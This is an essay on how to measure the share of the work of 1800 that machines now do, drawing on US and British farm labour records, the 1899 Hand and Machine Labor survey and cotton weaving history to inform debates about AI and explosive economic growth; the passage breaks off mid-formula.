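# Most of the work of 1800 is already automated: why automation milestones need a base year

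## The claim and the terms it depends on

About three-quarters of American workers farmed in 1800, compared with about one in seventy in 2025. Weiss (1992), in *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, put the 1800 share at 74.4% of the labour force, counting free and enslaved workers aged ten and over. An older estimate by the economist Stanley Lebergott was 83.3%, partly because he assumed that more of the enslaved population worked in farming. For 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, counted 2.2 million people in agriculture out of 163.5 million at work, or 1.4%. This share is not exactly comparable with the 1800 figures because it starts at age 16 and excludes the unemployed, but correcting for those differences would not close the gap. Kassel (2023), in *Agriculture and its related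 industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*, counted jobs instead of people and found a share of 1.2% for 2022. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics table of jobs by sector shows 0.9% for 2025, but it excludes self-employed farmers.

This history has become evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect economic growth to speed up many times over once AI can do a large share of human work. Sceptics reply that machines took over a large share of human work once before, and growth continued at an ordinary pace. Maxwell Tabarrok makes a strong version of the historical claim in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, which is about wages rather than growth. He writes that machines now do almost all the tasks that people did in 1800. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an article for the Computer History Museum, also says that machines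 took over most tasks long ago. Neither gives a count. The argument from this premise to a conclusion about growth appears in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 written debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu.

### The argument in steps

1. Machines now do most of the work that people did in 1800. (A factual claim.)
2. Growth in the richest countries did not explode while this happened. In the United States, output per person grew by roughly 2% a year for more than a century. (A factual claim.)
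3. So moving a large share of an economy's tasks to machines is not enough, by itself, to cause explosive growth. (An inference from the two facts.)
4. So if AI took over a large share of today's tasks, that alone would not be enough either. (A further inference, which assumes that automation by AI would resemble the earlier kind.)

The fall in farming's share of employment supports the first step but doesn't prove it. The share can also fall because a country imports its food, and it measures where people work rather than how grain is threshed. The United States has more people in farming now than in 1800, 2.2 million against about 1.3 million, but its whole labour force has grown about a hundredfold. Records of labour time per bushel or per acre are better evidence.

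Step 3 relies on a single case of large-scale automation without explosive growth, which is enough to show that such automation does not guarantee explosive growth. It does not show that automation holds growth back, or what the same change would do if it came faster. For example, if automation eventually multiplied an economy's output by a hundred, growth would average about 2.3% a year over two centuries, or about 20% a year over twenty-five years. Machines could end up doing the same share of tasks in both cases.

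Clancy holds that explosive growth needs either much faster automation or the automation of everything, and Besiroglu accepts that one or the other is most likely necessary. They disagree mainly about whether AI would repeat the pattern of earlier automation. Besiroglu thinks that earlier machines each took over a small segment of production and forced costly changes around it, while sufficiently capable AI could take over many tasks at once. Clancy points out that the incentive to automate and spending on research have both risen for a century, yet growth has not picked up. The premise that most of the work of 1800 is already automated has to be clarified first, because "most of the work" and "automated" can each mean several things.

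### Tasks, mechanization and automation

A task is a distinct piece of work needed to make a good or provide a service, such as threshing grain or checking an invoice. Researchers can choose how finely to divide work into tasks. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a long study of how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative, divides work as finely as possible, so that a machine either does a task or does not. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), uses broader tasks. It treats "till the soil" as a single task even though the procedure has changed from working by hand, to using an ox and a plough, to using a tractor that steers by satellite.

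Mechanization means using powered machines for work once done by hand, often with a person still operating them. Automation means shifting a task from people to machines, and in the strict sense no person takes part in it.

A combine harvester shows why the difference matters. It cuts the crop, separates the grain from the straw and cleans it in one pass, with a driver in the cab. If the task is "harvest the wheat", the farm has mechanized it but not automated it, because the driver is still part of the work. If the list of tasks is finer, threshing is fully automated, because nobody beats the stalks or touches the grain. Driving the combine is then a separate human task, one that did not exist in 1800. Tabarrok notes more generally that automation often creates work for the people who build, supervise and maintain the machines. Tasks can also move from mechanized to automated over time.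 Weber mentions semi-autonomous combines, and a combine that needed no driver would automate the harvest in the strict sense as well.

The safest wording of the first step is therefore that machines, many with human operators, now do most of the work of 1800. The claim that this work is "automated" is sound for the operations inside the machine but weaker for whole jobs such as bringing in a harvest.

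Economic models draw the line in their own ways. For Jones and Tonetti, automation is the switch of a task from labour to capital, which here means machines and equipment. A firm makes the switch when

ψₖ / r ≥ ψₗ / w

where ψₖ is how much of the task one unit of capital does, r is the cost of renting that unit, ψₗ is how much of the task one worker does, and w is the wage. If a threshing machine costs ten times as much per hour as a farmhand, it takes over once it threshes at least ten times as much grain. The driver fits awkwardly here. Either capital or labour can do a task in this model, each without the other, so a combine with someone in the cab has to enter as at least two tasks.

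Other definitions are looser because they depend on what machines could do. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), people can perform every task, and an automated task is one that capital can also perform. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses an intermediate definition, in which AI can "readily" perform a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations that prioritised them could finish them within a year. For AI to be able to fully automate the task, there must also be enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace all the workers.

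These distinctions matter for comparisons with 1800 because the historical claim is about tasks that have already switched to machines. Suppose AI could do half of all tasks but firms have so far handed over a tenth of them. A milestone of "half of all tasks" has then been met if it refers to what AI could do, but is a long way off if it refers to what firms have handed over.

### How to calculate an automated share

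"Most of the work of 1800" is a share, and so is a milestone such as "AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks". Every such share needs a base year: the year whose tasks, and whose weights for them, define the total. Weights express how much each task counts, for instance by the hours that people spent on it. To get the automated share, add up the weights of the base-year tasks that machines do now, and divide by the weights of all the base-year tasks:

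share automated at time t = Σ wᵢ aᵢ(t) / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over every task i on the base-year list. The weight wᵢ stays fixed at its base-year value, and aᵢ(t) is 1 if machines do the task at time t and 0 if people do.

The formula, applied to 1800 and weighted by number of workers, gives a rough threshold for the first step of the argument. Farm work makes up 74.4% of the total on Weiss's figures. Even if people still did everything else as they did then, machines would be doing half of the work of 1800 once they did about 67% of the farm work. On Lebergott's higher figure, the threshold is 60%. So the claim can hold despite considerable doubt about workshops, shops and households, provided that the evidence for farming is strong.

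The formula involves three unstated choices, which a made-up farm can illustrate. In the base year, people on the farm spend 50 hours a week ploughing, 30 threshing and 20 keeping accounts. Machines later take over the ploughing and threshing. Weighted by hours, the automated share is 80%.

One choice is which tasks to list. If the household also spent 100 hours a week on unpaid cooking, spinning and child care, including those tasks lowers the share to 40%. New tasks complicate the list. Jones and Tonetti give "repair the computer" and "enter data into a spreadsheet" as examples of work that did not always exist, but they keep a fixed list and treat inventions as new procedures for doing old tasks. A list for 1800 is fixed too, so it excludes computer repair, however many people do it today.

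Then there are the weights. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping pays four times as much as an hour in the field. Weighted by pay instead of hours, the automated share is 50%, with no change in what the machines do. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses pay. Each cognitive task counts in proportion to the money that people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = (total earned by people while doing the task) / (total earned by people)

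Under this rule, unpaid work has no weight. Jones and Tonetti instead give each task in their production function a share parameter that represents how important the task is for output.

The last choice is whether to count tasks that machines already did in the base year. Say a watermill ground the farm's grain from the start, saving 100 hours a week of hand grinding. If the mill counts, the automated share starts at 50% and ends at 90%. If it doesn't, the share goes from zero to 80%. Weighting by pay tends to leave these tasks out, since nobody earns a wage for work that a machine does. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* addresses the choice directly in one of its measures, the amount that AI adds to cognitive output. It compares output with that of a world that has no AI developed after 2020, so AI already in use by then is part of the starting point.

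The automated share of the farm's work has come out as 80%, 40%, 50% and 90%, though machines had taken over the same two jobs in every case.

### Explosive growth and transformative AI

Clancy and Besiroglu define explosive growth as growth at least ten times as fast as the average of the past century, lasting a decade or longer. Output per person has grown at about 2% a year, so explosive growth would be 20% a year or more. Clancy calculates that ten years at 20% would bring about ninety years of progress at the old rate, roughly the change from covered wagons to rockets.

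*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets a higher threshold for growth but requires it for less time. The threshold is met in a year when gross world product, the output of all countries together, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes growth that is only recovery from a crash. The 20% and 30% thresholds are closer than they look because each is about ten times the recent growth rate of what it measures. World output has lately grown at around 3% a year, faster than output per person in the United States.

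Transformative AI is a different test, met by AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate as one example of such a change. Some authors make that rise the definition, which makes the two tests the same. They are better kept separate, because the Industrial Revolution is transformative by definition, yet it never brought growth near 20% a year. World output took 223 years to double in the period ending in 1820 and 33 years in the period ending in 1913, a large acceleration that still brought growth to only about 2% a year.

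Clancy's position depends on this distinction. Clancy agrees that AI able to do most or all human tasks would be transformative, but puts the chance of explosive growth at only 10% to 20%, compared with Besiroglu's 65%. Clancy argues that electricity, modern chemistry and the computer each remade daily life, yet would be hard to find on a chart of American growth. The history since 1800 could therefore be strong evidence against explosive growth from partial automation without giving any reason to expect that AI would change little.

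### Which countries the claim covers

The claim is about the United States and other rich countries. According to *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), 916 million people worked in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 2023, or 26.1% of all employment worldwide. The share was 5% in Europe and 46% in Africa. Many of these people use machines, so the figures do not measure how much farm work is still manual. They do show that the move out of farming, the main evidence for the first step, is far from complete worldwide.

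The second step needs the same limit, for a different reason. As Besiroglu reminds Clancy, China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore have all had periods of double-digit growth. Those economies were catching up by using technology that richer countries already had. The steady 2% comes from a country at the frontier, which had to wait for new technology to be invented.

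## Farm work since 1800: employment and labour-time records

By 1800 most British workers already worked outside farming, while about three in four American workers still farmed. By 2025 the share of workers in farming was close to 1% in both countries.

| Share of workers in farming | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | 74% | 31% |
| About 1850 | 60% | 24% |
| About 1900 | 38% | 11% (men only, England and Wales, 1911) |
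| About 1950 | 11% | under 11% |
| 2025 | 1.4% | about 1.2% |

### Where the early figures come from

The American figure for 1800 is a reconstruction. Weiss divided the population into five groups by age, sex and whether people were free or enslaved, and multiplied the size of each group by the proportion likely to have been working. County records from 1820 and 1840 suggested that about 75% of rural enslaved people aged ten and over worked in farming. Weiss applied the 1820 proportion to 1800, while Lebergott had used 87% to 90%.

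Weiss estimates the 1850 farm share at 59.7%, and Lebergott at 54.8%. The census that year listed many people only as labourers, and earlier researchers had counted all of them as non-farm workers. Weiss reclassified 630,000 of them as farm workers, which brought the ratio of farm workers to rural population in the free states into line with later decades. The shares for 1900 and 1950 come from Olmstead's *Agriculture*, a chapter in a collection of American historical statistics.

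The British figure for 1801 depends more on assumptions. In *The Sectoral Distribution of the Labour Force and Labour Productivity in Britain*, Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011) started from a list of families by occupation that Patrick Colquhoun published in 1806. About 600,000 of the 2.2 million families on it were labourers, cottagers or paupers with no stated industry. Broadberry and colleagues assigned 64% of these to farming, a ratio from military surveys of 1522. They also assumed that women did 30% of all days worked. Nicholas Crafts had earlier put all the unassigned families in farming. Doing the same here would raise farming's share from 31% to about 38%.

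*How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2024) estimates farm employment from over a million wills and probate inventories. Farmers were 20 times as likely as labourers to leave such a document, so the researchers corrected the counts using baptism registers, which covered every class. They estimate that 47% of men in England and Wales worked in farming in 1701, 42% in 1813–20, 28% in 1851 and 11% in 1911. The 1813–20 figure is well above Broadberry and colleagues' 34.5% for 1801, but both are far below the American share.

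*Agriculture in the United Kingdom 2025*, the annual report of Defra, the British farming ministry, puts the number of people in agriculture in Great Britain in 2025 at 394,000, or about 1.2% of the workforce. An OECD count in FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026) is lower, at 290,000, even though it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes forestry and fishing.

### Why a falling employment share is a poor measure of automation

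The share of men in England who worked in farming fell from 64% in 1601 to 47% in 1701, before farms had reapers or tractors. Farming became more productive over that century, since fewer farm workers per head of population fed the country, but powered machines played no part. Shaw-Taylor (2026), in *The occupational structure of Britain c.1379-1911*, describes the labour force as shifting into manufacturing that was itself low-technology and labour-intensive.

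Farming's share of workers can fall without machines, partly because demand for food grows more slowly than income. If every worker in every industry became twice as productive, families would have twice the income but would not eat twice as much. They would spend most of the extra money on other things, so farming would need a smaller share of workers even though its productivity had risen no faster than in other industries.

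The share also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American wage and salary employment in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting was just under 1.5 million in both 2015 and 2025. Its share of all jobs fell from 1.0% to 0.9% because total employment grew by 11%. The bureau expects slightly more of these jobs in 2035 but a smaller share, 0.8%.

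Trade can move farm work abroad. Food imports became a major part of the British diet only after 1851, according to Shaw-Taylor, so they cannot explain the earlier decline. On Defra's figures, the United Kingdom produced food worth 60% of the value of the food it used in 2025. If Britain grew the rest at home with the same labour per pound's worth of food, the farm share would be about 2% instead of 1.2%. Trade therefore accounts for little of the fall from 31%. Historians disagree about whether to adjust for it. The economist Gregory Clark raised the British farm share for 1817 to allow for imports, and Broadberry and colleagues objected that he had not made the same adjustment for the modern countries he compared it with.

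Some of the work has moved to other industries. A farmer in 1800 bred draught animals, grew their feed and spread their manure, while a modern farmer buys tractors, fuel and fertiliser that other people make. In 2025 British farms spent £21.6 billion on feed, energy, fertiliser, maintenance and other running inputs, more than the £15.9 billion of value they added. Some of the feed came from other farms, but much of the remaining spending paid for labour that is not included in counts of farmers.

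### Labour time per bushel

Hours of work per unit of crop avoid several of these problems. They don't fall merely because families buy more clothes or because a country imports its grain. *Labor Used to Produce Field Crops*, published in 1964 by the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, has estimates going back to about 1800.

| | About 1800 | About 1840 | About 1900 | 1950–54 | 1960–63 |
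|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, hours per 100 bushels | 373 | 233 | 108 | 27 | 12 |
| Wheat, hours per acre | 56 | 35 | 15 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Wheat, bushels per acre | 15 | 15 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 25.1 |
| Corn, hours per 100 bushels | 344 | 276 | 147 | 34 | 11 |
| Cotton, hours per bale | 601 | 438 | 284 | 107 | 49 |

The labour needed to grow a bushel of wheat fell 97% between 1800 and the early 1960s. It had already fallen 71% by 1900, when farms had almost no tractors and horses still supplied most of the power. Tobacco was the exception among the main crops, because growers spent more hours per acre on it in 1960–63 than in 1910–14. Hours per pound fell only because yields doubled.

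The decline continued after the end of the series. *US labor productivity per hours worked has grown* (2022), a USDA Economic Research Service article in Western Livestock Journal, reports that American farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2017 while hours of farm labour fell by more than 80%.

The wheat figures cover direct work on the crop, including hauling it to storage or a local market. They leave out machinery repairs, fence mending, business trips and record-keeping, so they probably understate the labour on a modern farm by more than on an old one. They also exclude the labour of making machines and fertiliser. Even if the omitted work doubled the modern figure to 24 hours per 100 bushels and added nothing to the figure for 1800, the hours per bushel would still have fallen by 94%.

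The early estimates are less certain. Parker and Klein (1966), in *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10*, collected labour times from plantation records and from reports by farmers competing for agricultural prizes. Their estimate for 1839 is 317 hours per 100 bushels, about a third more than the USDA figure for 1840. Both sources give 35 or 36 hours of labour per acre, although Parker and Klein leave out hauling. The estimates differ mostly because Parker and Klein put the yield at 11.3 bushels per acre, while the USDA put it at 15.

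### What else reduces the hours

Besides machines, better seed and more fertiliser also reduce labour time per bushel, because they produce more grain from the same ploughing. For wheat, this effect is small compared with the total reduction. If yields had stayed at 15 bushels per acre, the 2.9 hours per acre of 1960–63 would have come to about 19 hours per 100 bushels, still 95% below 1800. Yields mattered much more for cotton, where hours per bale fell by 92% between 1800 and 1960–63 but hours per acre fell by only 74%.

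Where farmers grew wheat also affected how much labour it took. Parker and Klein tried to separate this effect from mechanization by changing one factor at a time. They kept the wheat-growing regions and yields of 1839, substituted the labour times of 1907–11 for each operation, and found that 100 bushels would have needed 129 hours instead of 317. They attributed about 60% of the total improvement in wheat's labour productivity to mechanization alone, 17% to the westward movement of farming and 8% to higher yields. Most of the rest came from mechanization and westward movement together, because the new machines saved the most labour on western land.

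Even the 60% may include more than the effect of machines. Parker and Klein counted any fall in labour time within a region as mechanization, so the figure would also include time saved by larger fields. Climate helped too in the dry plains states, where on much of their land farmers could skip tying the cut wheat into sheaves and standing it up to dry. Western Livestock Journal's *Quantity of ag labor has declined over time* (2025) notes that farm workers now have more education than in the past, so an hour of their labour is not quite the same input.

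### One crop through its tasks

Wheat is a good crop to follow because every main step in growing it has changed hands at least once.

| Task | About 1820 | About 1890 | About 1930 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughing | Walking plough behind an animal | Horse-drawn plough with several blades | Tractor and plough | Drive or supervise the tractor |
| Sowing | Scattering seed by hand | Horse-drawn seeder | Seeder behind a tractor | Load the seed and drive |
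| Reaping | Sickle | Horse-drawn binder, which cuts and ties the stalks | Combine | Drive the combine |
| Threshing | Flail, a hinged stick for beating out the grain | Threshing machine | Combine | Check and adjust the machine |
| Hauling | Cart | Horses and wagon | Truck | Drive the truck |

Olmstead gives 50 to 60 hours of labour per acre with the tools of 1820, 8 to 10 hours with those of 1890, and 3 to 4 hours with those of 1930. The last two figures appear to describe well-equipped farms, since the USDA average was still 15 hours in 1900 and about 9 hours in the early 1930s.

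Animals already pulled the plough in 1800, while a person walked behind it all day. John Froelich built the first successful petrol tractor in 1892, but American farms had only about 1,000 tractors in 1910. They had 246,000 in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1963. The satellite steering that Jones and Tonetti mention now does part of the driver's job. Since the 1980s some farmers have reduced or given up ploughing, relying more on herbicides to control weeds. In those cases the labour disappears because the farmer has dropped the task, without a machine taking it over.

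Reaping took more people because ripe grain soon falls from the stalk. One worker cut the wheat with a cradle, a scythe with a frame to catch the stalks. USDA Bulletin 627 gives two acres as a fair day's work with this tool. A second worker spent the day tying the cut wheat and standing it up to dry. Cyrus McCormick invented a mechanical reaper in 1831, but farmers didn't begin using reapers in significant numbers until the 1850s. Hiram Moore and J. Hascall invented a combine in 1836, but American farms had only about 1,000 combines in 1910. A combine that one person could operate appeared in 1935, and American farms had more than a million combines in 1963.

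According to Parker and Klein's figures, an acre of wheat in 1839 took about 14 hours of ploughing, harrowing and sowing, 14 hours of harvesting and 8 hours of threshing. By 1907–11, ploughing, harrowing and sowing took about 5.5 hours, harvesting 2.4 and threshing 2.8. The reaper and the thresher, alone or combined with other improvements, accounted for over 80% of the gain from mechanization.

Corn tasks were mechanized in a different order. In the nineteenth century, farmers saved labour mainly by replacing the hoe with a horse-drawn cultivator, and they still picked the ears by hand. American farms had no mechanical corn pickers in 1910 and 820,000 by 1963. A single date for the automation of farming would hide these gaps of fifty years or more between tasks.

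### Household work that the records leave out

People in 1800 also spun yarn, carried water, washed clothes, cooked, and looked after children and the sick, mostly without pay. Employment statistics omit this work, but a full list of what people did in 1800 would include it. *Origins and Expansion of the Male Breadwinner Family*, an article on nineteenth-century Britain, stresses how much households provided for themselves beyond what they earned.

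The omission is large. Broadberry and colleagues assume that 42% of British women aged 16 and over were in the labour force in 1801, compared with 97% of men. By their population figures, nearly two million women were outside it, more than the 1.4 million workers of both sexes they count in farming. Many of the women in the labour force must also have cooked and washed at home.

Machines have taken over these tasks unevenly. Factories now do almost all spinning. In homes with a water supply, pumps and pipes have replaced carrying water, and they run without an operator, so this is a clearer case of automation than the wheat harvest. A washing machine scrubs, rinses and spins, but someone still sorts, loads and folds. People still do almost all the work of looking after small children.

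No survey recorded how many hours households spent on each of these tasks in 1800, so any total would be a guess. Including those hours could still change the headline claim considerably. If unpaid work took half as many hours as all the work in the employment figures, farming's share of the American total would drop from 74% to about 50%.

### How much of the farm labour of 1800 machines now do

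If a task counts as automated once machines do the physical work, even with a driver, American crop records support an estimate that roughly 75% to 95% of the farm work of 1800 has been automated. The top of the range is the fall in hours per acre for wheat, and the bottom is the fall for cotton up to 1960–63. Hours per acre are the safer measure because they exclude the direct effect of higher yields. The cotton figure is probably too low for today, since machines harvested 96% of the American crop by 1968. But farm work in 1800 also included tending animals, clearing land and mending fences, which the crop records do not cover.

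The strict definition, with no person taking part, gives a much lower figure. On a modern wheat farm, people still drive or supervise the machines that plough, sow, cut and haul. But threshing happens inside the combine, and nobody needs to tie the stalks and stand them up to dry. Threshing took about 23% of the labour on an acre of wheat in 1839. Tying and drying took perhaps another 19%, if they made up half of the harvest work, an assumption based on the two-person team in the USDA bulletin. Together they come to a little over 40%.

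The automated share of farm work therefore ranges from about 40% to 95%, and most of the gap depends on whether a task that still needs a driver counts as automated. If it does, the share exceeds the 67% threshold, and automated farm work alone makes up more than half of all work in the American employment figures. If it doesn't, automated farm work makes up only about 30% of the total, and manufacturing would have to contribute a good deal for most of the work of 1800 to count as automated.

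## Manufacturing: task-by-task records of hand and machine work

In some of the most advanced American factories of the 1890s, about half of the steps in making a product used steam or water power. The figure comes from *Hand and Machine Labor*, a survey that the US Department of Labor published in 1899 after five years of work. According to *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019), Congress ordered the survey in 1894, when many Americans worried about what machinery was doing to jobs, and noted that the men who knew the old methods were "fast passing away". The survey bears more directly on the claim about 1800 than employment figures do, because it lists individual tasks and the tools and power used for each.

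### How the survey worked

The survey covered 672 products, of which 626 were manufactured goods and the rest came from farming, mining and transport. The department defined each product narrowly, for example as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced calf shoes with single soles. For each product, its agents recorded a hand method, as in an artisan's shop, and a machine method, as in a modern factory. They listed every task in order, with the time it took, the workers who did it, their pay, their tools and the source of power, if any. The digitized version has over 20,000 tasks, according to Atack, Margo and Rhode's *De-skilling*.

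The agents documented the machine method with little trouble by visiting large factories, copying figures from the books and payrolls, and questioning managers and foremen. The hand method was harder to document because they could find no suitable shop still using it for about three-quarters of the products. They searched instead for old records, or for employers and workers who had once made the product by hand. One set of figures dated from 1813. The agents then scaled all the times to the same quantity of output.

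They also matched the two lists, giving each hand task the number of the machine task that did the same work. Carroll D. Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, wanted to calculate overall averages from these links but concluded that the data were too complicated. The economic historians Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode did the calculation more than a century later.

Atack, Margo and Rhode present their main results in *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022). They dropped every product whose hand method already used some power, which left 551 products and 4,405 matched steps. A matched step is a task, or a small group of tasks, that starts and ends with the product in the same condition under the hand and machine methods. Factories used steam or water power in 55% of these steps, and on average a step took 17% of the labour time it had taken by hand.

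Atack, Margo and Rhode report similar time savings in two other papers. Their 2019 article gives an average reduction of about 86% for whole products, including tasks with no match. The often-quoted 85% comes from *Mechanization Takes Command* (2020), an earlier version of the 2022 article, and refers to matched steps in a larger sample.

In this research, a step is "mechanized" if it used steam or water power at any point, so a sewing machine driven by a foot pedal does not count. The share of steps that ran without a person must have been far smaller than 55%.

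### A hundred pairs of shoes

The survey's entry for men's laced shoes compares a shoemaker who made one pair with a factory that made 1,500. Making the shoes by hand took 72 tasks, and the factory method took 173, 80 of which used steam power. The 2019 article traces several of these tasks.

The shoemaker began by tracing the customer's feet and carving a last, the wooden form around which a shoe is built. This took 54 minutes a pair, or about 91 hours for a hundred pairs. The factory did neither task. It bought lasts in standard sizes from a specialist supplier that turned them on a lathe, and it used them for thousands of pairs. Both tasks disappeared from the shoe factory's list, but some of the work had moved to another firm. The shoes had also changed a little, because they no longer followed the shape of one customer's feet.

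Choosing the leather was one task for the shoemaker, who could cut the uppers for a pair from one hide. It became eight tasks in the factory, where the parts came from different hides and workers had to sort and match them by eye. Factory workers still cut out parts with scissors and knives.

The shoemaker trimmed excess leather with a hand-held knife. In the factory, a powered machine did the cutting while its operator held the unfinished shoe upside down and turned it quickly against the blade. A careless movement could ruin the shoe. Attaching the sole changed more, because a heavy-duty sewing machine combined two tasks that the shoemaker had done separately with different awls: fixing the stiffening piece under the arch and attaching the outsole. The factory also needed people to fire the steam engine and maintain the machines, which the shoemaker had never had to do.

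### How mechanization changed the list of tasks

Shoes were typical in that the factory's list was longer. For watch movements, the number of tasks rose from 347 to 881. Across 610 products, the 2019 article sorts the tasks by what happened to them:

| What happened | Share of hand tasks | Share of factory tasks | Factory tasks using steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task matched one task | 67% | 46% | 44% |
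| One task split into several | 13% | 15% | 56% |
| Several tasks merged into one | 11% | 4% | 76% |
| Several tasks became several others | 4% | 2% | 59% |
| Task dropped | 4% | – | – |
| New task | – | 33% | 36% |

Two-thirds of the old tasks remained recognizable as single tasks, and only 4% disappeared. But a third of the factory's tasks were new. Engineers and firemen, who ran the steam engines, accounted for 15% of the new tasks. Supervising, inspecting, packing and similar work made up another 20% or so. Someone had to check the finished product because no single worker was responsible for it any more.

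New tasks took 16% of production time in the factory, while the dropped tasks had taken 3% of production time when the work was done by hand. Atack and colleagues infer that replacing old tasks with new ones raised the demand for labour on balance. That is doubtful for a fixed quantity of goods, because the factory needed only about a seventh of the old labour time. Its new tasks therefore took roughly 2% of the old total, slightly less than the dropped tasks had. Factory employment grew because factories made far more goods.

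Including the new tasks in the list lowers the headline mechanized share from 55% to 47.5%. The 55% figure is the relevant one for a list of tasks fixed in 1800.

Counting tasks can also mislead, because some take much longer than others. One of the survey's factories made steel garden rakes in 16 tasks. For a dozen rakes, cutting the iron with water-powered shears took 2 minutes and 24 seconds, while inspecting the rakes and overseeing the works took 24 minutes and used no power.

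### How much of the time saving came from power

Steam and water power account for only about a quarter to a third of the gain in productivity. To estimate this, Atack and colleagues compared powered and unpowered steps in making the same product. This removed differences between, say, shoes and saw blades that would affect every step. In simplified form, their equation is

ln(factory time / hand time) = product effect + step-type effect + λM + error

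where M is 1 if the factory used power in the step and 0 if it did not. The step-type effect allows for differences between single tasks and groups that the factory had split or merged. Logarithms turn proportional savings into amounts that can be added up.

The estimate of λ was −1.037. Since e^−1.037 is about 0.35, a powered step took about 65% less time than it would have with only the savings common to the product. Power was used in 55.2% of steps, so it contributed 0.552 × −1.037 = −0.572 to the average change of −1.761, or 32.5% of the total.

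Unpowered steps had also become much faster. The same estimates imply that an average step without power took about 30% of its old time, compared with about 11% for a step with power. The tasks still done by hand in factories made up nearly half of the matched steps and produced much of the gain, although Wright had believed they were mostly "simple and unimportant".

The 32.5% could be too high, because factory owners had the most reason to use steam for the steps where they expected to save the most time. Some of those steps might have become unusually fast even without steam, and a simple comparison would attribute the whole gain to steam.

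To deal with this, the researchers used the verbs in the survey's descriptions of hand work. A colleague on the team who knew the history of technology saw only a list of the verbs and judged which activities machines could have done anywhere in the world by 1900. The feasible activities included "cutting", "sewing" and "stitching", but not "overseeing", "finishing" or "marking", which depended on human judgement. Steps with a feasible verb were about 32 percentage points more likely to use power in the factory. The researchers then estimated the effect of power using only the differences in its use that the verbs predicted, a technique economists call instrumental variables. This lowered the estimated share of the gain due to power to 23.5%.

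The method works only if the verb affects the time saved only through the use of power. This may not hold, because cutting is repetitive, and a worker who did nothing else might have become faster at it even without steam. The method would then give power too much credit. The result is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 34% of the gain, which includes the first estimate. In the 2020 version, Atack and colleagues graded the verbs on a four-point scale, and the correction raised the share due to power to between 31% and 33% instead of lowering it. In all of these versions, power explains less than half of the gain.

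After power, division of labour was the largest measured factor. An artisan might do every task in making a product, while the typical factory worker did only one. Workers who specialize can take the tasks they are best at and lose less time switching tools. In the 2022 article, two measures of specialization account for 16% of the productivity gain, about half as much as power does in the same calculation. The age of some hand records accounts for another 9.5%, since older shops tended to be slower. Shorter working days and large-volume production contribute between 2% and 3% each. About a third of the gain remains unexplained.

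The figures for specialization and the other factors are correlations, without a correction like the one based on verbs. Specialization and power were also related, because better transport gave factories larger markets, which made it worthwhile both to divide the work more finely and to install expensive machinery.

Factories also relied less on skilled workers, who on average accounted for 44% of the labour in matched steps under the hand method and 13% in the factory, according to *De-skilling*. Atack and colleagues attribute only 16% of the change to power and find that the division of labour mattered considerably more. A factory could therefore replace a craftsman with a less skilled worker without mechanising the task.

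### Why the results don't describe all of manufacturing

The department wanted to compare the most modern machine methods with the most old-fashioned hand methods and did not choose its products or factories at random, so the contrast is larger than the average change in American manufacturing. Atack and colleagues calculate that if all manufacturing had made the same gain as the survey shows, output per worker would have grown by 1.8% a year over the nineteenth century. They roughly estimate actual growth at 1.5%. Compounded over a century, these rates give a sixfold gain in the survey and about a four-and-a-half-fold gain in manufacturing as a whole.

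The survey also left out some products, such as bicycles, because nobody had ever made them by hand. That is reasonable for measuring what happened to old tasks, but it excludes some of the new industries of the time. The published tables also largely omit bookkeeping, cleaning the premises and moving raw materials into the workshop. Many of these factory jobs probably still relied on hand labour.

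All the factories were American, and the records end in the 1890s, when electric motors had barely begun to replace steam engines. A longer history is available for cotton weaving, one of the first industries to mechanize.

### Cotton weaving from the handloom to the power loom

During the nineteenth century, power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but the number of factory weaving jobs grew, according to the economist James Bessen in *Toil and Technology* (2015).

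A handloom weaver raised and lowered sets of lengthwise threads, sent a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread through the gap, and pushed each new thread against the finished cloth. The weaver also let out more thread and wound up the cloth. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008) explains that the first power looms did all of these tasks. People still mended broken threads, freed jammed shuttles and replaced the bobbin when its thread ran out. Replacing the bobbin remained manual until the Northrop loom appeared at the end of the nineteenth century.

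A skilled weaver could look after two of the early power looms. By 1902 an American weaver looked after seven or eight and produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as a handloom weaver had a century earlier. That is a fall of about 96% in labour per yard. Bessen's later article gives 98%, which would mean fifty times as much cloth per hour. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reports a nearly thirtyfold rise in labour productivity in cotton textiles, or a fall of about 97% in labour per unit.

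These figures don't measure the share of weaving tasks that machines took over. New weavers might keep a power loom running only 20% of the time because they were slow to notice and fix faults. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen, 2012) concludes that much of the growth in output per hour came from better workers, who spent less time watching the looms. As in the survey's factories, other changes besides the machines also saved labour.

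Weaving jobs could increase because people bought so much more cloth. The number of workers that an industry needs is

workers = output demanded / output per worker

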